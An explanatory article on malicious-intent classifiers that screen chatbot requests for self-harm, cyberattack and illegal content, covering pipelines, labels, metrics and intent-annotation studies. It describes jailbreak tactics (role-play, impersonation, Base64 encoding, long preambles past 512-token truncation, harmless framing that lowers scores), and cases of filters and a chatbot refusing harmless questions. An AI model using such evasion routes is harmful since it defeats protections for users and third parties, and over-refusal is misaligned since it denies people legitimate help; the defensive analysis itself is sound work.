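# Malicious-intent classifiers: detecting coerced requests for self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions

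## What an intent classifier decides and what counts as a coerced request

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate more of it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, including those for help with self-harm, cyberattacks or other illegal acts. This training sometimes fails, and some users deliberately try to break it. Many developers therefore add a separate filter, such as a malicious-intent classifier (intent classifier for short). This program takes the text of a request and returns either a harm category or the probability that the request has a harmful purpose. It does not answer the request, but the software around it uses the result to pass the request on, stop it or send it elsewhere.

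### The path of a request

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a small system that first looks for encoded passages in a user's message and turns them back into plain language. A compact language model then converts the message into a list of 384 numbers, and a classifier reduces the list to a single score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the team's threshold of 0.25, the user gets a standard refusal and the chatbot never receives the message. Otherwise, the message goes to the chatbot. For real use, the paper also recommends sending messages with scores close to the threshold to a human reviewer or a slower, larger model.

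The chatbot itself may refuse a message that passes the filter. Some companies also run classifiers while the chatbot generates its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, part of its developer documentation for Claude models, describes classifiers that can block a request before any output or cut the answer off partway. The response usually includes a policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and the developer can have the request sent automatically to another Claude model. Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on two recent models also check files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

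Detection can also happen after the conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, lists three layers: refusals by the model, system-level monitors, and offline detection of misuse. A flagged conversation doesn't have to be blocked, and a flat refusal would do little for someone in acute distress. OpenAI announced that it would route some conversations with signs of such distress to a reasoning model, a slower model that works through the context before it answers.

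### Topic, purpose and wording

Filters often combine three questions into one score: whether the topic is sensitive, whether the purpose is harmful, and whether the wording is meant to get around a refusal.

Suppose a history student asks a chatbot when the Morris worm, an early piece of self-spreading software, disrupted the internet, and what sentence its author received. The chatbot declines, perhaps because of the word "worm". The student tries again, claiming to be a professor whose job depends on the answer and insisting that the chatbot must not refuse. The topic is sensitive because it involves a cyberattack, but the purpose is harmless and any encyclopedia has the answer. The wording is plainly an attempt to get round a refusal. A filter with a single output has to give this request one score, which depends on whether the people who labelled the training examples were judging topic,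 purpose or wording.

A classifier that confuses a request's topic with its purpose can block harmless requests, as Anthropic found with its own product. The company launched its Claude Fable 5 model with classifiers that blocked almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this affected people who wanted help with lab results or symptoms. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, described the harmless uses in detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests, but gives no figure for this. The classifier also still blocks professional work in virology and toxicology, where legitimate and dangerous projects can look alike.

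A request's wording can also differ from its purpose. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses one yes/no test for attempts to bypass safeguards and another for harmful content, and the second test does not flag text that discusses a harmful subject without enabling harm. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) provides more direct evidence. Its researchers trained a small neural network to sort prompts into four classes, combining direct or disguised wording with benign or harmful intent, and it classified 94.06% of test prompts correctly. However, the network's input was the internal state of a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) after that model had processed the prompt, which a stand-alone filter would not have. The test prompts also came from the same collection as the training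 prompts, WildJailbreak.

Purpose is the hardest of the three to establish from text. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a question about igniting fireworks, which might come from someone preparing a display or someone building explosives, and can be worded identically by both. OpenAI responded, beginning with GPT-5, by training the model on the safety of its answer instead of on a verdict about the user's input. This is a good argument against relying on an intent classifier alone, at least for knowledge that honest and dishonest people ask for in the same terms. The argument is weaker when the text reveals the purpose, as when a user names a victim.

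Sometimes the purpose of a request shows only over a whole conversation. For its system card, OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the intent. OpenAI has also said of ChatGPT that an ordinary-looking request can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. A classifier that receives one message at a time misses those signs. It can estimate only apparent purpose, which is the likelihood that someone who sends these words, with nothing else known about them, wants something harmful.

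### What makes a request coerced

A coerced request is a harmful request that comes with pressure or disguise meant to make a chatbot give what it would otherwise refuse. It is commonly called a "jailbreak", though people also use that word for the technique by itself. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a paper on detecting such prompts, divides them into a payload, which is the harmful request, and a template, which is the setting that appears to justify it. The history student's second message has something like a template but no harmful payload, so it is not a coerced request. Some templates are also sent without a payload, as a general demand that the chatbot comply with whatever comes next. Such a message does not yet ask for anything harmful, so a classifier trained only on harmful payloads may well miss it.

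Users pressure chatbots in a few common ways. They may ask the chatbot to role-play a character who is not bound by its rules. They may pose as a doctor, a police officer or the chatbot's developer. Some threaten bad consequences if the chatbot does not answer, while others appeal to grief, urgency or loyalty. Users may also hide the harmful request instead of arguing for it, for example by encoding the text or placing it inside a task that looks harmless.

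None of these forms is harmful in itself, since doctors do write to chatbots and novelists do ask them for characters. Ahmed and colleagues' cleaning step searches for phrases that state a research or teaching purpose, but they caution that such phrases are not conclusive because legitimate prompts contain them too. A mistake would do the most damage in self-harm cases, where an apparent emotional appeal may be a plain account of how the person feels. Treating it as manipulation would then be wrong and unkind.

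The word "coerced" can also mislead because some requests aim to coerce a person. For example, a user might ask, politely and with no cover story, for messages that would push a classmate towards self-harm. The purpose is extremely harmful, but the request is direct because the user puts no pressure on the chatbot. A user who invents an elaborate fiction to obtain malicious code is pressuring the chatbot but not a person. A request can also do both. Someone may also type a harmful request because another person is forcing them to, which the text may not show. An intent classifier should catch the request about the classmate because of its purpose, while a filter that looks only for tricks of wording would miss it.

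### Encoders and guard models

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. An encoder is a language model that produces vectors rather than text. It takes in the whole text at once and adjusts each token's vector according to the tokens around it, so "charge" has a different vector in a sentence about batteries than in one about a court case. BERT is the best-known encoder, and PhoBERT is its counterpart for Vietnamese.

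To classify a request, a program needs one vector for the whole of it. Reflex-Guard takes the average of the token vectors:

$$\mathbf{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{h}_i$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and **h**ᵢ is the vector of token *i*. The result, **e**, is a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text. The encoder is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, but such texts can have different purposes. In *Safe-Embed*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024) compared a question about the best way to steal a car with the same question about a car in the video game GTA 4. Most of the encoders they tried placed the two close together, although only one concerns a real theft.

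A guard model is a large language model, usually with a billion parameters or more, trained to judge whether text is safe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, about 360 times as many as the 33 million in Reflex-Guard's encoder. A guard model commonly gives its verdict in words, and it can also give reasons for it. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) describes safety classifiers trained to write out their reasoning, then the underlying intent of the prompt, and then the label "harmful" or "unharmful". An encoder with a classifier on top returns only a number or a category.

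### Scores, thresholds and errors

A filter flags any request that scores at or above a set threshold. Its performance is measured by counting the requests on each side of that threshold. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

A filter that screens 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, might flag 90 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful requests it flags, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it flags, is 5%. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is 90 of 135, or 67%. A third of the requests it flags are therefore harmless, even though it flags only 5% of all harmless requests. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all incoming requests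 that are harmful, and falls as harmful requests become rarer. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.77. Accuracy is a poor guide because this filter classifies 94.5% of requests correctly, while a filter that flagged nothing would still classify 90% correctly.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI has said that some content ChatGPT should have blocked got through, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning its thresholds in response. Ahmed and colleagues report that one version of Reflex-Guard had a recall of 94.7% and a false positive rate of 5.4% at a threshold of 0.25.

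ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on any threshold. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the ROC AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high value means that the classifier ranks requests well, but the operator can still pick a bad threshold.

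### Why put a small model in front of a large one

A chatbot can already refuse requests, and most published arguments for putting a filter in front of it concern time and money. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, includes Meta's figures for its Prompt Guard 2 filters. On a data-centre graphics processor, the 22-million-parameter filter takes 19.3 milliseconds per check and the 86-million-parameter filter takes 92.4. In *GLiGuard* (2026), a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters responded up to 16.6 times faster than much larger guard models, and its average F1 on harmful prompts was within 1.7 points of the best. A guard model with 27 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in the same comparison. Some filters may not need a graphics processor. In one test setting in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a decision-tree method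 running on ordinary processors came within one point of F1 of a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model (one that had further training on labelled examples), at about a fifth of the deployment cost.

The abstract of *Reflex-Guard* reports a recall of 95.9% and a time of 37.6 milliseconds, but the two figures belong to different classifiers, and the time leaves out overheads. The three leading versions averaged between 53 and 70 milliseconds end to end, still well below the 255 milliseconds that Ahmed and colleagues give for Llama Guard 2, an older guard model.

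Large providers combine small classifiers with stronger ones. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic screens all Claude traffic with a linear probe, a very small classifier that takes the chatbot's internal numbers as input, and sends what it flags to a stronger set of classifiers. OpenAI ran a similar two-tier system against biological misuse on GPT-5. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) provides a pair of open models for the same arrangement, one with 0.8 billion parameters that checks every request and one with 4 billion for borderline cases. Harmful requests that the first stage misses never reach the second, so the recall of the whole system cannot exceed that of its first stage. This is a reason to set the first threshold low and let the second stage clear the false alarms.

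A small filter can also run on the operator's own machines. Ahmed and colleagues stress this for healthcare, finance and legal services, where sending a client's words to an outside moderation service may break data rules.

A filter adds more protection when its mistakes overlap less with the chatbot's. Suppose a chatbot wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests and a filter misses 10%. Only 1% get past both if their failures are independent, but 10% do if they fail on the same requests. For this reason, OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards". A separate encoder probably has an advantage over a probe here, because a probe reads the chatbot's internal representation of a request, and a disguise that distorts that representation may mislead the probe too. Separately trained systems are still not fully independent,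 since the same rewording may fool both.

The chatbot's and the filter's errors on harmless requests add up. If the chatbot refuses 2% of these requests, the filter blocks 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated, nearly 7% go unanswered. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned users before the model's release that the extra checks would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

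## Labels for self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions

An intent classifier learns what counts as harmful from example requests labelled by people, or by language models working for them. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels. If the labellers marked every message about suicide as harmful, the classifier will probably flag a message about it from a bereaved parent. The proportion of each label also affects what the classifier flags. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, Alibaba, 2025) describes early experiments with the training data for a family of open guard models. Doubling the ratio of safe to unsafe examples, from an even mix, made a model more permissive, so that it marked as safe some borderline requests it had previously marked unsafe.

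### Three categories and their look-alikes

A benign look-alike can share most of its words with a harmful request, as in these invented cases.

| Category | Harmful request | Benign look-alike | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, the user | Someone asks for a way to hurt themselves | Someone says they have had thoughts of suicide and wants to talk | The user |
| Self-harm, another person | Someone wants messages that will push a classmate towards self-harm | A parent asks how to talk to a child who self-harms | The person the messages are aimed at |
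| Cyberattack | Someone wants to break into a company's accounts | An administrator wants to test her own company's login page | The system's owner and everyone whose data it holds |
| Illegal instructions | Someone asks how to forge a prescription | A novelist asks how pharmacists spot a forged one | Patients, the public and sometimes the user |

Self-harm needs two rows because the person in danger may be the user or somebody else. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* describes a safety test built around "malicious or vulnerable users", and the two groups need different treatment. A user who discloses distress has not asked for anything harmful. If a user asks for a method, they are in danger and an answer could kill them, but only a user who wants to harm another person is malicious in the ordinary sense.

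Many label schemes blur these differences. The self-harm label in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), from Nvidia, covers encouragement, confessions of an intent to harm oneself, and almost any discussion of the subject outside a context such as a passage from a book. A classifier trained on that label would learn to put disclosures of intent and encouragement in the same class. The definition in *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, is narrower and covers statements that encourage, condone or enable self-harm. If a person expresses an intent to harm themselves, it also counts any reply without links to health resources as inappropriate, however supportive the reply is.

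*Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), a family of encoder-based filters, has separate labels for suicidal thoughts, requests for lethal means and encouragement of suicide. At least one Vietnamese scheme also has a separate crisis label. Separate labels let the surrounding software respond differently to each case, but they leave fewer training examples for each label, and self-harm examples are already scarce. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a seven-category scheme that gives self-harm its own category, which leaves that category with limited training data.

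Defenders and attackers often need the same information about a computer system. If a company announces a flaw in its web server software, an administrator may ask a chatbot how to tell whether a server runs the affected version. An attacker looking for victims may ask exactly the same question. Only the administrator has permission to examine the server, but nothing in the question shows who owns it. Some requests contain hints, such as the name of a target or a wish to stay hidden from its owner. Even that wish is not conclusive, because companies hire testers to imitate intruders, and a realistic test may require them to go unnoticed.

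Opir's scheme includes explicit labels for harmless requests on sensitive subjects, including defensive cybersecurity, so that a classifier can train on text about attacks without learning that the subject itself is harmful. This should help when a defender's wording differs from an attacker's, for example when the defender asks how to repair a flaw. It can't help with the question about the server version, and attackers can also borrow a defender's vocabulary.

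Illegal instructions are the hardest of the three categories to define, because the label depends on the law as well as on harm. In most of Canada an adult may grow a few cannabis plants at home, while in Singapore the same act can lead to prison. A classifier that receives only text usually can't tell which country the user is in, since people write in English in both. Test designers have mostly kept to conduct that is a crime almost everywhere. One example is AILuminate, a widely used safety test run by MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations, describes the test's hazard list as focused on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions. Operators have to settle local differences themselves. They may not want to follow every local law, since some countries punish criticism of their rulers, and a classifier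 trained to apply such a law literally would flag a dissident who asks how to publish an article.

Novelists, historians and researchers ask about crime for legitimate reasons. A novelist may ask about poisoning, and a historian may ask how smugglers avoided customs officers during Prohibition. The amount of detail requested is often a better guide to intent than the subject, since a novelist needs a convincing scene but rarely a working procedure.

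### Current hazard lists

AILuminate sorts hazards into twelve categories. The current version of its assessment standard, 1.4, keeps that list, according to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026). Qwen3Guard has nine categories. Both lists only roughly match the categories of self-harm, cyberattack and illegal instructions.

| | MLCommons | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
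| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Cyberattack | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent illegal acts |
| Illegal instructions | Violent crimes; non-violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; indiscriminate weapons; intellectual property | Violent; non-violent illegal acts; copyright violation |
| Other | Hate; defamation; privacy; sexual content; specialized advice | Sexual content or acts; personal information; unethical acts; politically sensitive topics; jailbreak |

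Both lists put hacking in the same category as theft and drug offences, so an operator who wants to handle cyberattacks differently needs additional labels.

MLCommons judges the chatbot's answer and uses the request only as context. It gives each answer two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the answer treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that materially helps the user carry it out. In nine of the categories, an answer breaks the standard if either score is 2, so an answer that condemns an act can still fail if it explains how to do it. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts, and specialized advice has its own rule about disclaimers.

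An intent classifier runs before there is an answer to score, but its labellers can still use the standard by imagining a complete answer and asking whether it would score 2 on enablement. Under that rule, the novelist's question about forged prescriptions is probably harmless, because the answer would be general background, which scores 1. The rule also covers hate and defamation, where the text itself is harmful, because a complete, reusable piece of such writing can score 2 even if it contains no instructions.

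Qwen3Guard aims to flag requests that try to elicit unsafe answers and requests that "raise potentially harmful topics". The second criterion depends on topic, so it could include a person who only discloses distress. The jailbreak category applies only to requests and covers explicit attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. It describes a request's wording while the other categories describe its content, so a disguised request for malicious code fits two categories. The seven-category scheme leaves out jailbreaks and assigns them to separate models.

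### Four ways to label a request

The simplest scheme has two labels, harmful and harmless. It suits a filter that can only block or pass a message, but it doesn't record the reason for a decision or allow for doubtful cases. The Qwen Team added a middle label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on an operator's policy. To find such cases, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict model and a lenient model on each half. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and the team marked a text as controversial when the two models disagreed.

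The treatment of these cases strongly affects test results. The Qwen Team tested the 8-billion-parameter model in a strict mode, which counts controversial requests as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, F1 was 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On Aegis, a test set from Nvidia, it was 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Since the model was the same, the gap comes mostly from how each set's labellers treated borderline requests. The headline average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each test set, but an operator can't make that choice for unfamiliar traffic.

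A classifier can also choose one category from several. Its probabilities then add up to 1, so a request that belongs in two categories may split the probability between them. Suppose a user wants to break into someone's account and use what is there to drive them to self-harm. The classifier might give 0.48 to cyberattack, 0.48 to self-harm and 0.04 to harmless. With a threshold of 0.5 for each harmful category, neither would trigger a flag, although the combined probability of harm is 0.96. The operator can avoid this by adding up the harmful categories before applying the threshold. Labellers who must choose one category also need tie-breaking rules. In Llama Guard's guidelines, for example, one category applies only to items that fit none of the categories listed above it.

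If a classifier scores every label separately, the same request can receive more than one label. Opir does this with 996 labels in three levels, from 16 broad categories to 854 narrow ones. Its encoder processes the candidate labels together with the text, so an operator can supply labels that were not in the training data. Real examples would be hard to collect for so many labels, and much of Opir's training text consists of prompts generated to fit them. Generating prompts from labels avoids disputes over which label is right, but the prompts are probably clearer than what people actually type.

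A written statement of the user's purpose is the most informative label. For example, "wants tips on aiming in a video game" explains why a message that repeatedly mentions rifles is harmless, and a reviewer can check it against the message. But these statements are slow to write, and they are hard to score because two correct ones may share almost no words.

### Training on written statements of intent

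*Paved with True Intents* builds a dataset of such statements and tests it in four kinds of training. The prompts come from the English part of WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful, harmless and disguised prompts. Three encoders trained on a tenth of these prompts scored the rest, and the dataset keeps those with an average harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65, where the encoders were least certain. WildGuardMix labels 70.1% of the selected prompts as adversarial, meaning they are worded to get around a refusal.

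Six university students, who saw only the prompts, then wrote one sentence describing the underlying goal of each. Their instructions were to leave out any trick of wording and not to guess at motives beyond what the text supported. They also rated harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to safe or harmful. The median annotation took 57 seconds. One prompt described a master poison-maker in an imaginary world and asked how to become an apprentice, and its annotator rated it "uncertain safe". After unusable items were removed, the dataset held 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

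At least two students had labelled 225 of the prompts, which allowed a check on their agreement. Simple agreement is misleading, because two people who label at random will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The students' kappa for safe versus harmful was 0.55. If chance agreement was about 50%, more than one in five pairs of their labels disagreed.

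They also gave 27.5% of the prompts a different label from the one in WildGuardMix. Among adversarial prompts, 18.7% were relabelled from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others, which suggests that disguises had caused errors in the original labels. The researchers had selected these prompts for their difficulty, so the rate of disagreement across all of WildGuardMix is probably lower.

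The table below gives the average F1 across five public test sets for each kind of training. All the models are general language models with 8 or 12 billion parameters.

| Training | Model | Average F1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on intents and labels | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.792 | 0.749 before training |
| Fine-tuning on intents and labels | Gemma 3 12B | 0.808 | 0.802 before training |
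| Preference learning, wrong labels | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.812 for the selected run; 0.795 over ten runs | 0.792 after fine-tuning |
| Preference learning, wrong intents | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.809 for the selected run; 0.786 over ten runs | 0.792 after fine-tuning |
| Imitating a larger model's reasoning | Gemma 3 12B | 0.822 | 0.811 with the new labels but no intents |
| Reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.818 without a reward for the intent |

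In fine-tuning, the model learned to write the student's sentence stating the intent, and then the label. Llama's F1 on the validation data was 0.750 when it learned both and 0.668 when it learned only the label.

Preference learning trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other. Here the preferred answer was the student's annotation, and the rejected answer was a mistaken reading that the model itself had produced. In one version the mistake led to the wrong label, and in the other the label was right but the stated intent was wrong. The selected runs improved on fine-tuning by about two points. Over ten runs with different sets of mistakes, however, the average gain was negligible for wrong labels and negative for wrong intents, so the evidence for this method is weak.

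For the imitation method, a larger model wrote out its reasoning and a smaller one learned to reproduce it. The experiments covered twelve pairings of larger and smaller models, each with human intents, machine-written intents and no intents. One of the two versions with intents won in nine of the twelve pairings, but if all three versions were equally good, one of those two would win about eight by chance. A more careful comparison changed only the annotations. The original WildGuardMix labels gave an average F1 of 0.800, the students' labels gave 0.811, and the students' labels and intents together gave 0.822, so half of the gain came from better labels.

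In reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each prompt. Attempts with the wrong label received no reward. Those with the right label received a higher reward if another language model judged that the stated intent matched the student's. Training with this intent reward produced the best result in the study, with a 95% interval of 0.824 to 0.847, which overlaps only slightly with the interval of 0.807 to 0.830 without it. The judging model agreed with an expert on 74% of a sample of 100 cases, while two people agreed with each other on 80%.

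The best model scored 0.836, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 without special training (0.815) and the strongest existing guard model in the comparison (0.809). Other guards did better on three of the five test sets. The researchers had also used separate portions of ToxicChat and Aegis 2.0 to choose between versions of their models, which may have given them an advantage on those two test sets. Writing out reasoning was slower, at about 25 milliseconds per prompt compared with about 5 for the fine-tuned Llama.

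None of this shows that written intents would help a small encoder, which cannot generate text. An encoder could still be trained on the corrected labels, and the researchers' comparison suggests those labels are worth having.

### Chatbots that state the intent before they answer

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) applied the same idea to the chatbot itself in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, training it to state what a user wants before responding. Their training set contained 100 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with the plain request behind it. From each pair, a larger model wrote out how to get from the disguised prompt to the plain request, followed by a safe reply. The correct intent was therefore known in advance, whereas the students in *Paved with True Intents* had to infer it. For the two open models, Yeo and colleagues added 500 harmless prompts with neutral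 statements of intent, so that the models would not learn to refuse whenever they stated an intent.

The test put 100 harmful requests to the chatbots under several kinds of attack. Another model rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success for the attacker. One attack uses a language model to reword a request repeatedly. With the defence in place, its success rate fell from 88% to 19% on Llama 3.1 8B, from 99% to 22% on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 98% to 40% on GPT-4.1 mini. Merely instructing a chatbot to analyse the user's intention was less reliable, and the same attack still succeeded 89% of the time on Qwen.

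The strict definition of success makes these results look somewhat better than they are. Against another automated attack, the trained Qwen model gave the most harmful kind of answer 49% of the time, and its average harm score was 7.5, so its other answers must have averaged about 5. That is well above the score for a clean refusal.

The training did not make the chatbots refuse more harmless requests overall. On 250 harmless questions with alarming words, such as one about how to "smash" an exam, refusals fell for Llama and GPT-4.1 mini. Llama's score on a set of science questions fell by 4.8 percentage points, while Qwen's did not change. Yeo and colleagues also gave the stated intents as extra context to chatbots without this training. This sharply reduced successful attacks on Llama and GPT-4.1 mini but did less for Qwen. The benefit of spotting a disguised request seems to depend partly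 on how readily the chatbot refuses once the request is plain.

### How far a text reveals its author's purpose

In both studies, "intent" means what a message asks for once any disguise is removed. A careful reader can often work that out from the text, but neither study tested whether a reader can tell why the author wants it. The students who wrote intents never met the authors and were told not to speculate. Their sentences about the same prompt were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between sentence embeddings (1 would mean the same direction), compared with 0.50 between their sentences and those of an untrained Llama model. This measures agreement between readers, who could still be wrong. A proper test would need messages whose authors' purposes are known, for example from volunteers who each write with a goal the researchers have assigned.

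A false purpose can mislead a classifier, as the fine-tuned Llama model's errors show. On WildGuardTest, a test set with many disguised prompts, 69% of its errors were harmful prompts that it had marked safe. In many of these cases, it had written down the cover story as the user's intent. On ToxicChat, many of its errors were harmless prompts that it flagged because of alarming words. For some of these, it had correctly described the intent as harmless but still marked the prompt harmful.

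Given this uncertainty, labellers can either accept the purpose that the author states or judge the request by its likely use, considering who tends to send such messages and what a full answer would let them do.

The main argument for judging by likely use is that anyone can claim an innocent purpose. A claim is useful evidence only if honest people make it more often than dishonest people do. Suppose that 1 in 100 people who ask a certain question mean harm, and that 30% of the honest ones mention their profession. If only 10% of the dishonest ones invent a profession, the chance of harm among people who mention one falls to about 0.3%. If 60% of the dishonest ones do, it rises to about 2%, and the claim is a reason for suspicion. If a filter accepts such claims, attackers have a reason to start making them, and the claims lose their value as evidence.

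Judging requests by their likely use means that a nurse or a security tester with a good reason for an unusual question is treated like everyone else who sends the same words. This can produce a filter that blocks by topic, as Anthropic's first biology classifier for Fable 5 did. A stated purpose can also change what a good answer contains. An administrator who wants to repair a flaw can get repair instructions, which are of little use to an attacker.

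A statement of harmful purpose deserves more trust than a statement of innocence, because few harmless people announce that they want to hurt a named person. Jokes and fiction are the main exceptions. How far a filter should trust a claim of innocence probably depends on how much damage a wrong answer could do. It can reasonably accept a novelist's word when the question is about forged prescriptions, but not when it is about a weapon that could kill thousands. MLCommons' standard for scoring answers has a similar rule. It allows stories to deal with many hazards, but Maple and colleagues note that for child sexual exploitation it makes no exception for stories and does not assume benign intent.

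A classifier should weigh users' claims differently when the subject is self-harm. People have little reason to invent distress, so it should treat a disclosure of distress as true. It should give much less weight to a user's claim that they need a method for a novel, because the answer would be just as dangerous to a user who had made the novel up.

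## Classifiers built on fixed sentence embeddings

A developer can build an intent classifier by using a pretrained encoder unchanged. The encoder converts each request into a sentence embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the developer trains only a small classifier on the labelled embeddings. This takes little computing power, and the developer can later replace the classifier without changing the encoder. However, the classifier can use only the differences between texts that the embeddings capture. If a harmful request and a similar benign one have almost the same embedding, no classifier trained on those embeddings will separate them reliably.

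### From a message to a vector

The cleaning step in Reflex-Guard, the filter by Ahmed and colleagues, decodes passages in Base64, a standard code that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An encoder trained on ordinary language extracts little meaning from the encoded text. In a test with 100 encoded harmful requests, Reflex-Guard flagged all of them when it decoded them first and only 7% when it did not. The published formula for recognising Base64 must be incomplete, because it accepts any four consecutive characters from the code's alphabet, including the word "help". A usable rule has to require a longer run of characters and check that the decoded result is readable.

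The cleaning step also looks for strings of meaningless characters, which some automated attacks add to a request. It leaves them in place because the encoder can handle them and their presence is a warning sign. Phrases about research or teaching set a flag that can lower the threshold for that message.

Reflex-Guard then puts the label "query:" in front of each cleaned message and encodes it with bge-small-en-v1.5, an English encoder from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). Ahmed and colleagues say that the label follows the model's guidelines, but *bge-base-en-v1.5*, BAAI's documentation for a larger model in the same family, lists a different instruction and says that the models work almost as well without one. The label probably does little harm as long as the developer uses it in both training and operation.

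The Reflex-Guard paper's formula averages the token vectors to get a single sentence embedding. However, the settings file in BAAI's *bge-small-en-v1.5* turns averaging off and uses the vector of the first token, a special marker that the software places before every text. The paper's printed code calls the model's standard encoding function, which normally applies those settings, so the filter probably used the first-token vector. A classifier can learn from either kind of vector, but one trained on averages may score badly if the live system gives it first-token vectors.

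BAAI's example code also cuts off any text after 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words. If a long story comes before a harmful request, the request may never reach the classifier. An operator can avoid this by splitting long messages, scoring each part and acting on the highest score, though a long message then has more chances to cause a false alarm.

The last step scales the embedding **e** to length one:

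$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert} = \frac{\mathbf{e}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}}$$

For example, the vector (3, 4) has length 5, so scaling turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Only its direction is left. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of how close two embeddings are, depends only on direction:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

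The dot product **u**·**v** multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, it equals the dot product. Raw similarities are easy to misread because each encoder has its own typical range. BAAI warns that scores from its models fall mostly between about 0.6 and 1, so two unrelated sentences can easily score above 0.5.

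### From a vector to a score

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier in common use. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

Here **x** is the embedding, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is the constant and *e* is the number 2.718 (rounded). For a 384-number embedding, the whole classifier consists of 385 numbers.

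In an invented example of such a classifier, each embedding has only two numbers. The first is high for texts about doing damage, and the second is high for texts that read like ordinary study or work, though real embeddings rarely divide up so neatly. Training has produced the weights (4, −3) and the constant −1.

| Request | Embedding | **w**·**x** + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain harmful request | (0.96, 0.28) | 3.84 − 0.84 − 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
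| The same request in a harmless frame | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.4 − 2.4 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
| A harmless request | (0, 1) | 0 − 3 − 1 = −4 | 0.02 |

The framed request is for the same thing as the plain one, but the harmless text around it has turned its vector away from the harmful side. The vector's cosine similarity is 0.8 with both the plain harmful request and the harmless one, so it lies halfway between them. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would let the request through, and a threshold of 0.25 would only just stop it.

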